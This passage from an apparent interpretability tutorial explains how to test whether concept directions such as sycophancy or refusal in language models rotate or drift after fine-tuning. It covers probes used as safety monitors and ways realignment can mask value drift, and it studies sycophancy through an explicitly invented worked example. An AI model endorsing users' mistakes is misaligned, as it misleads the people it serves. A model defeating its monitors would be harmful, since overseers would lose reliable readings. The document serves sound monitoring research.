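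Rescaling coordinates one at a time ignores correlations between them. Whitening accounts for these correlations by replacing the ordinary dot product of u and v with uᵀΣ⁻¹v, where Σ is a covariance matrix. The "causal inner product" has this form. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains that it is designed to make the directions for concepts that can vary independently perpendicular. Its Σ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors, which the model uses to score possible next tokens, rather than of activations on a set of texts. Two papers that report a "whitened" cosine may therefore have used different matrices. Further training can change either matrix, so a comparison between checkpoints should use the same matrix throughout.

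A researcher can check whether two directions would rank texts alike by computing the correlation between their scores on the same activations, which was 0.93 in the example. The correlation gives the most weight to the directions in which the activations vary most, whereas whitening gives those directions the least.

### Mean differences and logistic probes

A logistic probe's direction can change even if the class means stay where they are, as in the earlier example with added noise. It is also harder to estimate, because with 400 examples and 1,024 coordinates there are almost always many directions that separate the training examples perfectly, whatever their labels. The settings that limit the size of the weights determine which of these directions the fitting procedure returns.

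When Alpman and Altun partly adjusted their mean-difference directions for the covariance within each class, as a logistic probe does implicitly, the directions' reliabilities fell from 0.78–0.97 to 0.08–0.18. Two halves of the data from a single model then gave almost unrelated directions. Alpman and Altun's logistic probes had cosines of only 0.34 to 0.52 with the mean-difference directions from the same model and data.

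The cosine between a logistic direction at checkpoint 0 and a mean difference at checkpoint t would reflect both training and the change of method. Even with logistic probes at both checkpoints, the split-half cosine may be much lower than with mean differences.

### A cosine of 0.45 after reinforcement learning

Nabi found an average cosine of 0.453 between the directions separating reasoning problems from factual questions in a small Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning. Noise alone probably did not produce a cosine this low. With Nabi's 200 examples per class and 1,024 coordinates, two independent samples from an unchanged model would agree at only 0.45 if ρ were about 2.9. Varshney found values of ρ from 33 to 61 for harmful and harmless prompts, or 0.84 to 1.57 standard deviations per coordinate after dividing by √d. The same separation per coordinate in Nabi's data would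 give split-half cosines of 0.97 to 0.99. Nabi's separation is probably closer to Varshney's values than to 2.9, because maths problems and trivia questions are very different texts. Nabi also used the same prompts in both models, which would tend to raise the cosine.

The result is therefore reasonable evidence that the direction changed in the model's ordinary coordinates, but much weaker evidence of a change specific to reasoning, because the activations changed broadly. For the same prompt, the old and new activations had an average cosine of 0.99 at the first layer but 0.49 at the last. Nabi acknowledges that telling a specific rotation from a general one requires comparing the direction with unrelated ones. Tsatsos's control directions usually rotated about as much as the safety direction, so without that comparison a general rotation could be mistaken for a specific one.

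The cosine also varied widely between layers. It was high in the earliest layers, fell to 0.17 around layer 15, and partly recovered later. A monitor reads from particular layers, so the cosine at those layers is more useful than an average over all 28.

Logistic probes gave a similar average of 0.445, but this is only limited confirmation because they used the same examples and activations. Within one model, the logistic and mean-difference directions also had an average cosine of 0.85. The table lists four figures that would make the 0.453 much easier to interpret.

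| Missing figure | Question it would help answer |
|---|---|
| Split-half cosine in each model, layer by layer | How much of the shortfall from 1 is sampling noise? |
| Cosines for unrelated contrasts | Did this direction rotate more than others? |
| Cosine after rescaling by the original model's standard deviations | Did a few large coordinates determine the result? |
| AUC of the original direction on the trained model | Does the old direction still separate the two sets? |

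The software may also have contributed to the difference, since Nabi ran the original model in a custom implementation and downloaded the trained one from a public source. Running identical weights through both set-ups would test this.

### What a bootstrap cosine can hide

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used a bootstrap to estimate the noise in their refusal directions, which they extracted from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They used three methods to train Llama, Gemma and Qwen base models to refuse harmful requests: imitating example answers, imitating answers with written-out reasoning, and ORPO, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

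A bootstrap draws a new sample from the existing prompts with replacement, so some prompts appear more than once and others not at all. The bootstrap cosines were above 0.9, except in the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen models, where they were 0.7 to 0.8. Nguyen and colleagues describe the directions as highly stable outside these layers.

Bootstrap cosines can overstate the agreement between independent samples, because each bootstrap sample inherits the errors of the original sample. Suppose the two classes have the same true mean, so the extracted direction is pure noise. Each bootstrap direction consists of this noise plus new noise of about the same size, so its cosine with the original direction is about 1/√2 = 0.71. Two bootstrap directions have a cosine of about 0.5 with each other. The table converts bootstrap cosines into the agreement expected between two independent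 samples.

| Bootstrap cosine | Independent samples, if the bootstrap compares resamples with the original | Independent samples, if it compares resamples with each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 0.71 | about 0 | 0.59 |

If the Qwen cosines of 0.7 to 0.8 are between resampled directions and the original direction, they are close to what pure noise would produce. If they are between pairs of resampled directions, those layers have a usable but noisy direction.

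The exact bootstrap cosine matters for the other models too. In the late layers of Gemma, the directions from imitation and from ORPO had cosines of 0.72 to 0.8. If the bootstrap compared resamples with the original and gave barely 0.9, two independent samples from one model would have a cosine of about 0.77, so most of the gap between the two methods could be sampling noise. If it gave 0.98, independent samples would have a cosine of about 0.96, and the gap would mostly reflect a real difference between the directions.

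The cosines also did not match the models' behaviour. In all three model families, the refusal directions after imitation and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after training with reasoning. Yet imitation and ORPO had the least similar results on one set of attacks against Gemma, which succeeded 31.0% of the time after imitation, 7.9% after training with reasoning and 0.0% after ORPO.

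### Reading high, middling and low values

No fixed cut-off works for every model, but a researcher can compare a cosine with the split-half values at both checkpoints and with the cosines for unrelated contrasts.

A cosine close to or above the split-half values means the researcher has not detected a rotation, though with little data there could still be one. The model may also have drifted in a way that does not affect the cosine, such as a shift in its activations on ordinary prompts.

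A middling cosine is the hardest to interpret. If it is well below the split-half values at both checkpoints, the direction has probably changed. If it is also well below the cosines for unrelated contrasts, the change is probably specific to this contrast. Neither comparison shows whether the change is harmful or whether the old direction still works. Persona vectors with a cosine of 0.3 to the final ones still steered the finished model. Two versions of Mistral with cosines of 0.72 and 0.74 differed greatly in how often they gave harmful completions.

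When the cosine is low, the researcher should first check the split-half values. If they are also low, the data are too noisy to show whether the representation rotated. If they are high, the two checkpoints separate the contrastive sets along different directions. The representation may have rotated, or the prompts may now elicit something else, so the researcher should read the new responses before concluding that the trait changed.

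## How can the causes of a change be told apart?

Suppose that after the warmth training, the frozen reading of ordinary conversations has risen and the re-extracted direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the old one. The model may have become more sycophantic, but a shift of all activations combined with a general rotation could produce the same two numbers, and so could a side effect that occurs with any training data. No single test separates these explanations, so a researcher has to run several, each of which makes one explanation less likely.

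The procedure below assumes that the researcher has already checked the contrastive data and runs the same saved texts through every checkpoint.

### Every direction on every checkpoint

Both measurements fit into one table. Each row holds a direction, and each column holds the checkpoint whose activations that direction scores.

| Direction from | Activations of checkpoint 0 | Activations of checkpoint 1 | Activations of checkpoint 2 |
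|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 0 | Starting point | Frozen | Frozen |
| Checkpoint 1 | Reverse | Re-extracted | Frozen since checkpoint 1 |
| Checkpoint 2 | Reverse | Reverse | Re-extracted |

The first row holds a frozen probe's readings across checkpoints, and the diagonal holds the re-extracted readings. The entries below the diagonal are reverse readings, which come from applying a later direction to an earlier checkpoint. They show whether the difference that the later direction picks up already existed before the training.

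A longer series of checkpoints can also show when a change happened. Suppose the directions from checkpoints 0 to 2 work well on one another's activations, and so do those from checkpoints 3 to 5, but neither group's directions work on the other group's activations. Then the change happened between checkpoints 2 and 3.

Class gaps are a poor choice for the cells because they add no information beyond the lengths and cosines of the separating vectors. The AUC also reflects how widely the examples scatter. The researcher should compute the AUC on texts that were not used to extract the directions. Otherwise each direction has an advantage on its own checkpoint, which inflates the diagonal and can look like rotation.

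Reverse readings help distinguish changes with the same cosine. Throughout the next table, the cosine between the old and new directions is 0.8, and the activations have a standard deviation of 2 in every direction.

| Change | v_0 | v_t | Old direction, old model | Old direction, new model | New direction, new model | New direction, old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | (4, 0) | (3.2, 2.4) | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
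| Component added | (4, 0) | (4, 3) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Component lost | (4, 3) | (4, 0) | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

If training rotates the direction, the frozen probe does worse on the new model and the new direction does worse on the old one. If training adds a second difference between the two sets, the frozen probe works as well as before, but the new direction does worse on the old model. If training removes a difference, as it did in the model that stopped refusing harmful requests, the frozen probe does worse, but the new direction works equally well on both models.

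Researchers had traced refusal in chat models to a single direction. In a well-known reverse reading from 2024, they took that direction from four chat models and compared it with the activations of the corresponding base models, which do not refuse requests. The base models' activations had high cosine similarity with the direction on harmful instructions and low similarity on harmless ones, much as in the chat models. The researchers concluded that safety training uses a representation the base model already has.

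The result also shows that a direction's name can mislead. The "refusal direction" doesn't measure refusal in a model that never refuses, and a better guess is that it measures how harmful the request is. The harmful and harmless instructions also came from different datasets, so part of the separation may come from vocabulary, as in the experiments by Maruyama and Pace.

### Explanations that have nothing to do with the trait

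A low AUC in the first row means that the old direction fits badly, but it doesn't identify the cause. The fit can worsen even when the weights stay the same, as Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*. They adapted Gemma 2 2B to label toxic comments by changing only the context, using either an optimised instruction or learned vectors that the model attends to. A probe for the correct labels, fitted under the original instruction, had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.77 to 0.83 under that instruction, but only 0.16 to 0.73 on activations from the adapted contexts. Refitting the probe brought the scores back to between 0.74 and 0.80.

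The probe also transferred badly when the researchers added neutral padding of the same length, which made the model worse at the task, so poor transfer alone doesn't show that the adaptation had reorganised the label information. A new system prompt or chat template could break a frozen sycophancy probe in the same way, so researchers should keep the format identical at every checkpoint. If the new checkpoint requires a different format, running the old one in both formats shows how much of the change is due to the format.

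With the format fixed, the relative position is the cheapest test, since it needs only activations that the researcher already has. It removes any shift that the neutral and contrastive texts share. When the direction has rotated, the researcher can compute it along the old direction as well as the new one:

frozen relative position = w_0 · (n_t − m_t⁻) / (w_0 · v_t)

In case C, the 60-degree rotation, the formula gives 0.25 / 2 = 0.125, the same as before training. It becomes unreliable when the frozen gap in the denominator is close to zero, so it helps to check the AUC first.

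A rise in relative position could still be part of a broad reorganisation. To check, a researcher can extract directions for unrelated labels, such as prompt length or topic, at both checkpoints. Tsatsos did this for rotation, and the same comparison works for drift. If neutral prompts have moved by a fifth of the class gap along the sycophancy direction, and equally far along the directions for topic and length, the movement is probably not specific to sycophancy.

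A matched control run is needed to show how fine-tuning on harmless data would have affected the sycophancy direction itself, because the unrelated directions cannot show this. For the warmth training, the control could use the same questions with equally long replies in a plain tone.

*Represented but misread* compares a set of such runs. In each, OLMo 2 was fine-tuned on 20,000 ordinary conversations, and some runs added about 2,000 judgments of whether a person or an AI wrote a news article. One version of these judgments had correct labels, another had random labels, and a third asked an unrelated question about the article's topic instead. On new articles, the model's answers separated human from AI texts by 4.28 standard deviations after training on correct labels, by 0.13 after random labels, by 0.04 after the topic question, and by −0.30 after the conversations alone, so the gain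 came from the correct labels and not from practice at making judgments. How readily the model answered "AI" after training on random labels also varied a lot with the random seed, which is a good reason to run each control more than once.

### Realignment on unlabelled text

Realignment tests whether the checkpoints differ mainly in their coordinates. It fits a transformation that maps the new checkpoint's activations into the old checkpoint's coordinates, then applies the frozen probe to the mapped activations.

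1. Collect unlabelled texts, such as encyclopedia passages, that are neither contrastive data nor neutral prompts.
2. Run each text x through both checkpoints and save the activations h_0(x) and h_t(x) from the same layer and token position.
3. Compute the two means over these texts, μ_0 and μ_t, and subtract each from its own checkpoint's activations.
4. Find the matrix A that brings A(h_t(x) − μ_t) as close as possible to h_0(x) − μ_0, by the sum of squared distances over all texts.
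5. Check the fit on unlabelled texts that step 4 did not use.
6. Score any text at checkpoint t as w_0 · [A(h_t(x) − μ_t) + μ_0].

The researcher has to decide what A may do. If it may only rotate or reflect the activations, step 4 has an exact solution, known as orthogonal Procrustes. Sum the products of the centred activations over all texts,

M = Σ (h_0(x) − μ_0)(h_t(x) − μ_t)ᵀ

write M in its singular value decomposition as U S Vᵀ, and take A = U Vᵀ. Such a map preserves all distances. An unrestricted matrix can also stretch some directions and shrink others.

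In case C, a rotation fitted this way turns everything back by 60 degrees, and the frozen class gap returns from 2 to 4. In case A, only the neutral prompts have moved. If the encyclopedia passages have not moved, the fitted rotation changes nothing, and the neutral reading correctly stays at 2.

Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, monitored property, fine-tune, layer and random seed. In 105 of them, the frozen probe had not degraded enough to need repair. Realignment repaired the other 111, so none required new labels. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of the lost AUC or if its AUC rose above 0.70. This criterion was fairly lenient, but typical repairs went much further. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and realignment returned them to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Random rotations made the probes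 much worse, as did maps fitted on mismatched pairs of texts, so the repair depended on matching each text's old and new activations.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* examined what kind of map is needed to restore the probes. It used about 7,000 pairs of activations from small models with 256 coordinates, trained on template stories. An unrestricted linear map with an offset restored the probes in all nine cases. The finding that a rotation recovers only about half of the loss comes from three of these cases. In those three, maps that could change the activations in only one or four dimensions recovered almost none of the loss, while maps that were not pure rotations and could change 16 to 64 dimensions recovered nearly all of it. Only one of the three cases compared an earlier and a later checkpoint of the same model, and the other two compared models that had started from different random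 weights, so "about half" is a rough guide for ordinary fine-tuning.

The paper also describes losses that realignment cannot repair. In one experiment, extra training targets had made certain words easy to read from a model's activations. After 250 steps of training without those targets, the AUC of freshly fitted probes had dropped from about 0.99 to 0.84.

Despite these results, a rotation can carry probes between different models better than a more flexible map. Alpman and Altun compared a rotation with five more flexible maps, all fitted on 600 sentences. The flexible maps reproduced held-out activations better, with cosines of 0.66 to 0.71 compared with 0.60 for the rotation, but the probes carried over with them had a lower median AUC, at 0.81 to 0.85 compared with 0.88. Fitting on 20,000 sentences did not reverse the order.

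A quarter of the directions held 97% of the variance in the general text, so a map could fit well without capturing most of the others. But those other directions held 20% of the squared length of the probe for truthful statements, and 40% for the probe that separated hard from easy maths problems.

Ridge regression, one of the flexible maps, can make a probe appear to turn when the model has not changed, because it penalises large entries in the matrix. If the two checkpoints are identical, the correct map changes nothing, but ridge regression multiplies a coordinate with variance s² by s² / (s² + λ), where λ is the penalty per text. With λ = 4, a first coordinate with variance 100 keeps 96% of its size, and a second with variance 1 keeps 20%. A probe along (0.8, 0.6) then acts like one along (0.77, 0.12), a turn of 28 degrees.

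The two papers are easier to reconcile if the text used to fit the map matters as much as the type of map. The stories presumably varied along the directions used by the probes in that paper, whereas encyclopedia text barely varied along some of the directions that Alpman and Altun needed. When Alpman and Altun added code, dialogue and other languages to the 600 sentences, one probe for malicious prompts transferred better, with its AUC rising from 0.78 to 0.89.

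### How a map can erase the drift

Realignment suits a monitor for harmful requests better than a measure of value drift. A harmful request is still harmful after the model is trained further, so the monitor works better if the map undoes every change that training made. To measure drift, the map has to leave the change in values in place, but nothing in the fitting procedure identifies that change.

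The danger is clearest when the researcher fits the map on the neutral prompts themselves, because the measured drift is then exactly zero whatever the training did. The centred activations for these prompts average to zero, and step 6 adds μ_0, which is now the old neutral mean, so the realigned neutral mean equals the old one.

Encyclopedia passages make this less likely, but if training pushed all activations toward sycophancy, step 3 subtracts that push too. Centring cannot affect the relative position, which depends on differences between means. An unrestricted matrix still can, because when there are fewer fitting texts than coordinates, it can usually map each text's new activation exactly onto its old one.

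There is evidence that a map of this kind can reproduce learned behaviour. Aleksandrov and colleagues fitted a linear map with an offset from the original model's last-layer activations to those of the adapted model. Applying it to the original model during generation recovered 81% of the improvement from one kind of learned vector and 68% from another. Applying a constant shift instead did not improve on the original model. If a linear map can add a learned behaviour, a map in the other direction could plausibly remove it, at least when the text used to fit it resembles the task.

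Text close to the probe's subject repairs the probe better, but it is also more likely to contain the drift. The researcher can report the relative position with no map, with a rotation and with an unrestricted map. Testing the maps on a copy of the model deliberately trained on sycophantic replies also helps, because a map that removes much of that known change is unsuitable for measuring an unknown one.

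### Does the change reach the answers?

These tests all measure what a model represents, but a model's answers about a text can change while its representation of the text stays much the same. *Represented but misread* tested how well six base models and their post-trained versions could say whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Post-training made the answers less sensitive to the difference between human and AI texts in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average drop was 0.34 standard deviations, and Gemma 3 12B's sensitivity on textbook summaries fell from 1.64 to 0.68.

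The probes at the text positions still carried over between the two versions with little loss. Many of them scored at their ceiling, where a small change would not show. On short chat messages, where they scored below that ceiling, the largest loss in any model was 0.16 standard deviations. At the last position of the prompt, the average loss in the upper third of the network was 0.7 to 1.9 standard deviations.

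To locate the change, the study ran a base model and a fine-tuned version on the same prompt and copied the activations at selected positions from one to the other. In both models it traced for the textbook summaries, copying the activations at the text's positions made no difference from layer 14 of 32 onward, whereas copying those at positions after the text transferred much or all of the change. Before layer 14, copying the text's activations transferred part of the change in Apertus but not in OLMo 2.

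The pattern does not hold for every judgment. The study also asked models whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Fine-tuning greatly improved OLMo 2's answers, and copying only the statement's activations from the fine-tuned model at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement. The researcher should therefore take frozen readings both on the user's message and where the answer begins. A change only where the answer begins suggests a change in how the model uses the message.

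Steering and ablation test more directly whether the model uses a direction. In steering, the researcher adds the old and new directions separately to both checkpoints, at the same strength relative to the activations. If only the new direction changes the new checkpoint's answers, the later layers have adapted to the rotation. If both do, the old direction still matters in the new model. Ablation then removes each direction to show whether the behaviour depends on it.

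Random directions make a weak control if they point where activations hardly vary. *Represented but misread* used 50 random directions from the part of the space where activations varied most, and another 50 computed as differences between random halves of the same class. Truth was readable from the activations of OLMo 2 and Apertus before and after fine-tuning. But only the fine-tuned models changed their answers more when pushed along the truth direction than when pushed along the control directions. This fits a change in how the models use the truth information.

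A null result from steering with the average drift is hard to interpret. When Aleksandrov and colleagues added the average change in activations from their adapted contexts to the original model, they recovered about 2% of the improvement, no more than with a random direction. However, copying each example's own difference at a late layer from one adapted version to another transferred 83% to 92% of the difference in next-token predictions. The behaviour depended on how the change varied from one text to another, and averaging removed that variation.

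Behaviour on neutral prompts is the last test because it measures trait expression itself. The judge should not know which checkpoint wrote which reply. Testing behaviour under prompts that suppress the trait can also help with case B, where everything shifts together. If the shift is an irrelevant offset, the model should stay as honest as before when a system prompt asks for honesty. If sycophancy has grown everywhere, the model should give in more often even with that prompt.

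### A worked example

The table below gives invented readings from before the warmth training, after it, and after a control run on the same questions with plainly worded replies. The last two rows show the share of conversations in which the model endorses a user's mistake.

| Measurement | Checkpoint 0 | Warmth training | Control run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reading, neutral prompts | 0.50 | 1.70 | 1.06 |
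| Frozen reading, suppressing set | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Frozen class gap | 4.00 | 3.57 | 3.48 |
| Frozen relative position | 0.125 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Cosine with the old direction | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| AUC, frozen / re-extracted | 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.90 / 0.93 | 0.89 / 0.92 |
| Mistakes endorsed, neutral prompts | 10% | 24% | 11% |
| Mistakes endorsed, honesty prompts | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The frozen probe still separates the contrastive sets well after the warmth training, so its readings are usable. The new direction has an AUC of 0.89 on checkpoint 0, compared with 0.92 for the old direction. Each direction does slightly worse on the other's checkpoint, which suggests a rotation rather than a new or lost component.

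The frozen reading of neutral prompts has risen by 1.20, but much of that rise is not due to a change in relative position. If the relative position had stayed at 0.125, the reading would still have risen by 0.55, to 0.60 + 0.125 × 3.57 = 1.05. The remaining 0.65 comes from neutral prompts moving toward the sycophantic set. The control run also produced most of the shared shift, but only a small rise in relative position.

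The sycophancy direction seems to have rotated about as much as directions for unrelated labels. Its cosine between the two checkpoints is 0.85, within the range of 0.83 to 0.90 for twenty such directions. Applying a rotation fitted on encyclopedia passages brings the class gap along the frozen direction back to 4.1, close to the 4.2 along the new direction, and leaves the relative position at 0.30.

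An unrestricted linear map lowers the relative position to 0.19, but the researcher should not count this as evidence against real drift, because the same kind of map also removes about half of a change known to be real. In a copy of the model trained on openly sycophantic replies, it lowers the relative position from 0.60 to 0.30, while a rotation lowers it only to 0.57.

Adding the old direction to the warmth-trained model raises the share of mistakes it endorses from 24% to 40%, and adding the new one raises it to 43%. Adding any of 100 control directions instead leaves the share between 19% and 29%. Removing the new direction lowers the share to 17%, halfway back to the original 10%.

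The warmth training made the model more sycophantic in ordinary conversations, and the sycophancy direction contributes to this. The rotation is not evidence that the model now represents sycophancy differently. The shared shift does not look like sycophancy either, because it also appeared in the control run and the model is as honest as before when asked to be.

Half of the behavioural change survives ablation, and the readings do not explain why. Other directions may be responsible, or later layers may rebuild what the researcher removed. It is also unclear how much of the rise in relative position reflects sycophancy rather than caring language. The direction might partly measure caring language, and the control run did not include any. A second control run, on warm replies that correct the user's mistakes, would help to separate sycophancy from caring language.
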